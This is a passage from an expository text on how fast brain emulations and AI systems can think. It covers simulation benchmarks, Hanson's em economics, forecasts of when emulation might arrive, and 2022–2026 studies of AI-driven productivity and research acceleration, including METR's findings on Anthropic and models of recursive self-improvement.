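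Smaller systems can run faster than a brain. In 2022 researchers at Jülich in Germany simulated the neurons under about a square millimetre of cortical surface at roughly twice the speed of the real tissue. Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS chips run much faster than that, and Intel claims its Hala Point machine can run over a billion very simple neurons at 20 times biological speed.

| System | Neurons | Synapses | Detail | Seconds of computing per simulated second |
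|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Simple neurons, random wiring | 2,400 |
| K computer, cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Simple neurons, wiring based on typical anatomy | 578 |
| Lu and colleagues, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Simple neurons, wiring based on brain scans | 65 to 119 |
| Jülich, 2022 | 77,000 | 300 million | Simple neurons, wiring based on typical anatomy | about 0.5 |
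| Hala Point, 2024 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | Very simple neurons, not meant as a brain model | 0.05 (Intel's claim) |
| BrainScaleS, one wafer | about 200,000 | about 44 million | Simple neurons built as electronic circuits | 0.0001 |

The simulations in the first two rows ran on the same computer. The cerebellum model had 39 times as many neurons as the other model but half as many synapses, and it ran four times faster. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to how hard a simulation is to run, and most of the computation seems to come from the synapses. Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with 6,000 in the 2013 run.

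The large simulations have improved quickly. Measured by speed times number of synapses, Lu's system did roughly 100 to 170 times as much as the K computer had ten years earlier. A human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses. Another decade of similar progress would bring a network of that size to about real time, and three more decades would make it a million times faster. This extrapolation is rough because the models and their neurons' firing rates differ. It also assumes that simple neurons are good enough. The detailed ones Markram used need hundreds or thousands of times as many operations.

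### Why large networks are slow

A simulation has to update every neuron and deliver every spike to the synapses it reaches. Processors can easily divide the updating among themselves. Delivering spikes is harder, because each one may go to thousands of neurons whose data is stored elsewhere in the machine. A small network fits inside one or two computers, where messages travel short distances and much of the data stays in fast memory next to the processor. In a large network, processors spend more time waiting for messages and data.

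Faster processors don't solve this. Zanichelli and colleagues report that processing power has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, over twenty years processing becomes about 59,000 times faster, but the connections between chips become only about 29 times faster.

Memory is also a problem. The 2013 run used 24 bytes for each changeable synapse. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses would need 2.4 petabytes, and 1,000 trillion, the upper end of the usual estimates, would need 24 petabytes. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, so it could hold 100 trillion synapses but not 1,000 trillion.

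A simulation can reduce computation by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, instead of at every time step. Most neurons are quiet most of the time, so Zanichelli and colleagues think this could cut the computation by a factor of a hundred or more. It would help less in a network where many neurons fire at once.

Processor clock speed is a simpler obstacle to the popular speed-up factor of a million. Most simulations advance in steps of about 0.1 milliseconds. To run a million times faster than a brain, a computer would have to finish each step in 0.1 nanoseconds, but one cycle of a 2-gigahertz processor takes 0.5 nanoseconds. Adding more processors would not help, since none of them could complete one operation in time. A speed-up of 1,000 leaves about 200 cycles per step, which is difficult but not absurd.

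BrainScaleS avoids the limit because it does not calculate in steps. Its neurons are small electronic circuits whose voltages rise and fall as a real neuron's do, but about 10,000 times faster, so a day of activity takes less than nine seconds. This is the best evidence that electronic neurons can run thousands of times faster than biological ones. But the speed comes from giving each neuron its own circuit, so a larger network needs more silicon. A human brain has enough synapses to fill more than two million wafers, and the connections between wafers would slow the simulation down.

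Zanichelli and colleagues think the largest AI computing clusters may already be powerful enough to run a moderately detailed emulation of a human brain, if the connections between chips are fast enough. Their estimate leaves out the long-term changes in synapses that store new memories. Without these changes, an emulated person could think about a problem but could not learn from it or remember it afterwards.

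### What speed would cost

Robin Hanson argued in a 1994 essay and in his book *The Age of Em* (2016) that the speed of an emulated person, or "em", would depend on how much money was spent on running it. Because a brain does many things at once, he thought twice the hardware should run an em about twice as fast over a wide range of speeds. A thousand hours of thought would then cost about the same whether it took six weeks or one hour.

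The memory that holds the em costs money even while the em is thinking slowly, so the full calculation is roughly:

cost per subjective hour = processing cost + memory cost per outside hour ÷ speed-up factor

If processing costs $1 per subjective hour and memory costs 10 cents per outside hour, an hour of thought costs $11 at a hundredth of human speed, $1.10 at human speed and almost exactly $1 at a thousand times human speed. Very slow ems therefore waste memory. Above some speed, delays between the parts would make going any faster cost more than it was worth.

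Hanson guessed that typical ems would run about a thousand times faster than people. Managers might run faster than their staff to keep up with several teams. Ems who controlled large machines would slow down to match them, since thinking much faster than the machine could move would gain them little. Retired ems could live cheaply at low speeds. Hanson expected wages to fall until they barely covered the cost of the hardware, because owners could copy a good worker at will.

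The account makes economic sense, but it assumes that extra hardware brings extra speed, and the large simulations have not yet shown this at speeds near those he had in mind. At its fastest, Lu's system used about 900,000 processor-hours for each hour of simulated brain activity. If a processor costs $1 an hour, a simulated hour would cost $900,000. To compete with a person earning $50 an hour, the simulation would first have to be able to do the job, and its cost would have to fall about 18,000-fold.

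### When it might happen

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2008 that emulating a human brain should be possible before the middle of the century, if the electrical detail in the third row of their table was enough. In 2014 Sandberg combined guesses about computing, scanning and neuroscience in a model that gave a median arrival date of 2059, assuming emulation arrives at all.

Neuroscientists as a group expect a much longer wait. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 of them in 2025. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the connections between neurons and their strengths, which supports the idea that memories could be read from a preserved brain. The typical respondent put the chance that such a brain could be emulated at about 40 per cent. The median predicted dates for a first emulation were around 2045 for the worm, 2065 for a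 mouse and 2125 for a human.

Such forecasts are not very reliable, since nobody has a record of predicting brain emulation correctly. According to the McGovern Institute at MIT, many neuroscientists think the task exceeds current technology and computing power. AI is already making the tracing of neurons far cheaper, and if it keeps improving, it could also make tracing much faster. It would speed up experiments on living animals less, because researchers have to wait for the animal to move, learn or sleep. The survey's date for emulating the worm, which has 302 neurons, is the year Kurzweil expects the Singularity.

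## AI systems as faster thinkers, 2022 to 2026

Brain emulation may be decades away, but AI developers have already built systems that write faster than people can read. These systems, called large language models, are neural networks that engineers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, not copies of a brain. They became widely known in late 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by 2026 they could write software and run experiments for hours with little help. Whether or not these models think, they are fast and millions of people use them, so they provide better evidence of how useful extra speed is than any implant or simulation does.

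### Tokens per second

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a speed of 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5, which the American company Anthropic released in July 2026. That is about 2,400 words a minute, compared with 238 for an adult reading non-fiction and 160 for conversation. At one bit per character, it is roughly 210 bits per second, twice the rate of the link Vinge thought feasible in 1993.

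By this measure the speed-up factor is between ten and fifteen, far below the million that Vinge and Drexler imagined. But tokens per second is a poor measure of the speed of thought, because models differ in how much they write before they reach an answer. A model that writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning at 52.8 tokens a second takes nine and a half minutes, while one running at half that speed finishes in about three minutes if it needs only 5,000 tokens. An AI system also has to wait for the programs it runs, as a person does.

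The time to finish a whole job is more informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an upgrade that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, a job the company thought would normally take two to three days. Assuming eight-hour days, that is 8 to 12 times faster. However, Anthropic chose the example and made the estimate itself.

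### Running many copies

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A company can then run as many copies of the model as it has chips for, which makes language models the closest thing so far to Bostrom's collective superintelligence.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude agents worked in parallel on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Anthropic measured success on a scale from the weak supervisor's own performance (0 per cent) to that of the strong model when trained on correct answers (100 per cent). Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week, and the agents reached 97 per cent.

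The agents worked a total of 800 hours, roughly ten times what two people work in a week, so much of their advantage may have come from the number of agents. The computing cost $18,000, or about $22.50 an hour, which is cheap for research. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Von Neumann's majority vote improves reliability only if the parts fail independently, so a vote among a hundred copies will probably not correct an error they all share.

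### How models share what they know

Good expected fast exchange between machines, and models achieve part of it through shared weights. When developers train a model to do something new, every copy of the new version can do it. But what a copy learns during a job normally stays with that copy, unless it writes the lesson down or developers train the model again.

Models that work together therefore mostly send one another text, which is slow because the sender has to generate its message one token at a time. Some researchers have tried to pass the models' internal states instead, using the key-value cache. As a model reads, each layer stores two sets of numbers in this cache for every token, and the model uses them whenever it produces a new token.

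*Think Before You Speak* (2026) gives dimensions for Qwen3-8B, a fairly small Chinese model. With those dimensions, its cache stores 8 × 128 × 36 × 2 = 73,728 numbers for each token, or about 1.2 million bits at 16 bits per number. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 takes about 17 bits, so the cache is some 69,000 times larger than the text it represents.

An identical copy that read the same text would compute the same cache, so most of those bits are not new information, and sending them mainly saves the copy some computation. But a cache can convey more than a short summary would, and a different model may have extracted different information from the text.

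*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that copies of one model can share caches directly, but that different models generally need their caches aligned first. *Think Before You Speak* avoids training a system to do this by choosing pairs of Qwen3 models whose caches have the same shape. For other pairs, *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trains a small network to convert one model's cache and merge it with the other's. The combination was 6.4 to 14.2 per cent more accurate on average than the individual models. It was also about 3.1 to 5.4 per cent more accurate than having the models exchange text, and 2.5 times faster.

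That method assumes both models are working from the same text. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) tries to remove this restriction by compressing the sender's whole cache into a fixed-size summary that a receiver working from a different text can use.

Engineers can train a translator between two language models because they can run both on the same text as often as they like, which nobody could do with the two brains in Moravec's plan to share memories. Even so, sending vastly more bits than text carries improved accuracy only modestly. Text also has the advantage that people can read it and check what the models send each other.

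### Twice as many changes

Software companies provide the best evidence on what faster work achieves, because they record nearly every step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

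The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of this increase might have happened anyway. When He and colleagues compared each developer's change with that of coworkers in the same months, they estimated a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use, which is plausible, but the size of the gain remains uncertain.

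Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first adopted AI, and doubled only after about nine months of use. The gain was 44 per cent in newer parts of the code and a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older parts. The company did not limit spending, and its bill for one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer in nine months. The researchers therefore regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

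Gains may also depend on experience. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports on an analysis of more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. A study by He and colleagues found similar gains at most levels of seniority, perhaps because the later tools did more of the work.

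### Who reads the code

Total pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The company coped by having machines do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment from 39 to 21 per cent. The share with an automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

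Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and bug fixes followed AI-written changes no more often than new features did. But these measures miss flaws that take years to cause problems, such as code that nobody understands well enough to modify.

Pull requests written with AI took about 20 per cent longer to get from a first human review to acceptance, though they did not go through more rounds of revision. But a different study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that AI-written code needed 11.8 per cent more rounds. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, changes that people made with AI closed faster than those by people or AI alone, and most closed without any explicit review. Closing times do not show whether changes were accepted quickly because the code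 was good or because reviewers did not read it.

### From code to software

More code is useful only if it ends up in programs that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: programs that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

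| Stage of production | Activity after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to people, who still have to review the changes and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 is low. If the two inputs had equal weight at one stage, and the AI-assisted input grew *S* times while human effort stayed the same, the result would be:

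output = (½ × *S*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

Doubling the AI-assisted input gives 1.21 times the output, and even an unlimited amount gives only 1.26 times. Amdahl's law for a task that is half thinking has the same form, with −1 in place of both exponents, and allows up to a twofold speed-up. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the result suggests that human bottlenecks may limit software work more than a count of hours would imply.

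The benefit to users was smaller still. More new applications appeared in the main app stores from mid-2025, but total use of new applications in the three months after release did not rise. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether many of the additional applications were poor or people take time to find good ones. They also had little information on software that companies write for their own use.

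### Research inside Anthropic

Most predictions of an intelligence explosion depend on AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic has published more figures on this than its rivals, but many are self-reported.

| What increased | By how much | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Running speed of one small training program | 52 times | Anthropic, in its own test |
| Code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8 times | Anthropic, from its own records |
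| Researchers' output with AI, March 2026 | 4 times | 130 employees, estimating their own output |
| Output with the best internal model, autumn 2026 | 12 times | Employees, estimating their own output for METR |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | 1.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's data |

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. These figures measure the speed of the code, not how fast Claude thinks. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure depends on how inefficient the original code was and does not mean that real training became 52 times faster.

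Anthropic also says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. As engineers produced more code, human review became a bottleneck, which the company compared to Amdahl's law. It now also has Claude review every proposed change. In a test on past incidents, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them.

People's estimates of their own output are unreliable too. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, a Californian research group that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but people may be no better at judging how much AI helps.

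In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. On 5 November METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although people still directed the research.

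This is the best evidence so far that AI systems can speed up a whole field of research and not just the typing, but it is still hard to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in and gave it access to internal data. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot of the report, making METR's work harder for others to verify. He agreed with many of the conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

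The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump in ability, but the unreleased ones show that the acceleration is continuing. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

A bottleneck would produce roughly this gap between 12 and 1.9. If employees did the work that AI accelerates twelve times faster and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of 1.9 when that work originally took about 52 per cent of their time. The comparison is rough because 12 describes the newest model and 1.9 covers a whole year. METR did not see evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks.

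### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI can speed up AI research without starting an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. Their condition multiplies three effects:

return to research × effect of ability on research × effect of better algorithms on ability > 1

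They set the first effect at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate the third effect at 6.5. The condition therefore holds if each additional point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

The estimate of the actual figure starts from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from early 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. That is below the threshold, even though the fourfold figure is probably too high.

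A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably. At 9 per cent per point, each gain leads to a further gain about 0.56 times as large, for a total of about 2.3 times the original gain. In this simplified version of the model, progress could settle at more than twice its former pace without accelerating for ever, so METR's 1.9 does not show that the loop has passed the threshold.

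But Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September, before METR's report, and expected the effect of ability on research to rise. The employees' latest estimates, which are double those of a few months earlier, fit this expectation. If productivity really doubled and the newer AI system scored less than about 4.5 points higher, each point would have raised productivity by more than 15 per cent. The model also requires a figure for the productivity of the whole research process, including experiments, and employees' estimates cover only their own work.

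Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of chips could slow the loop, because researchers need them for experiments and some new algorithms help only in larger training runs. They also think progress may be narrow at first, with AI systems becoming much better at tasks a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, while improving more slowly at less well-defined ones.

### People and AI together

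Vinge wanted teams of people and computers to enter chess tournaments, and Licklider expected such teams to outdo either partner alone for a while. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this idea across 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners working alone. The losses were mainly in decisions, such as judging whether a review was fake. Teams did relatively better at creating things, such as text, and when the person was the stronger partner.

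Most of those experiments used older AI systems. In a trial from the same year, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those with only their usual resources scored 74, but GPT-4 alone scored about 90. The doctors with GPT-4 had access to better answers but often did not use them. The trial did not test how well GPT-4 collects facts from a patient, which is much of the work of diagnosis, because other doctors had already summarised the cases.

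Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest the next step without showing them what happened next. A separate Claude judged that Mythos Preview had the better idea 64 per cent of the time. In another 127 cases, where the person's choice had been good, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. A researcher who always knew when to take the model's suggestion would do better than either alone, but in practice people find out only afterwards whether their own choice was good.

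Working with AI may also change what people can do without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice sessions than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided. A chatbot that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of this harm.

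Experienced workers may also be affected. Doctors at four Polish clinics began using AI to help find growths in the bowel. Afterwards, the share of examinations without AI in which they found at least one growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

In early 2026, Anthropic's Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested 52 programmers who were learning an unfamiliar tool. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, while those without one scored 67 per cent, and the assistant did not make them significantly faster. Some of the largest differences were on questions about finding errors, the skill that reviewers of AI-written code need most.
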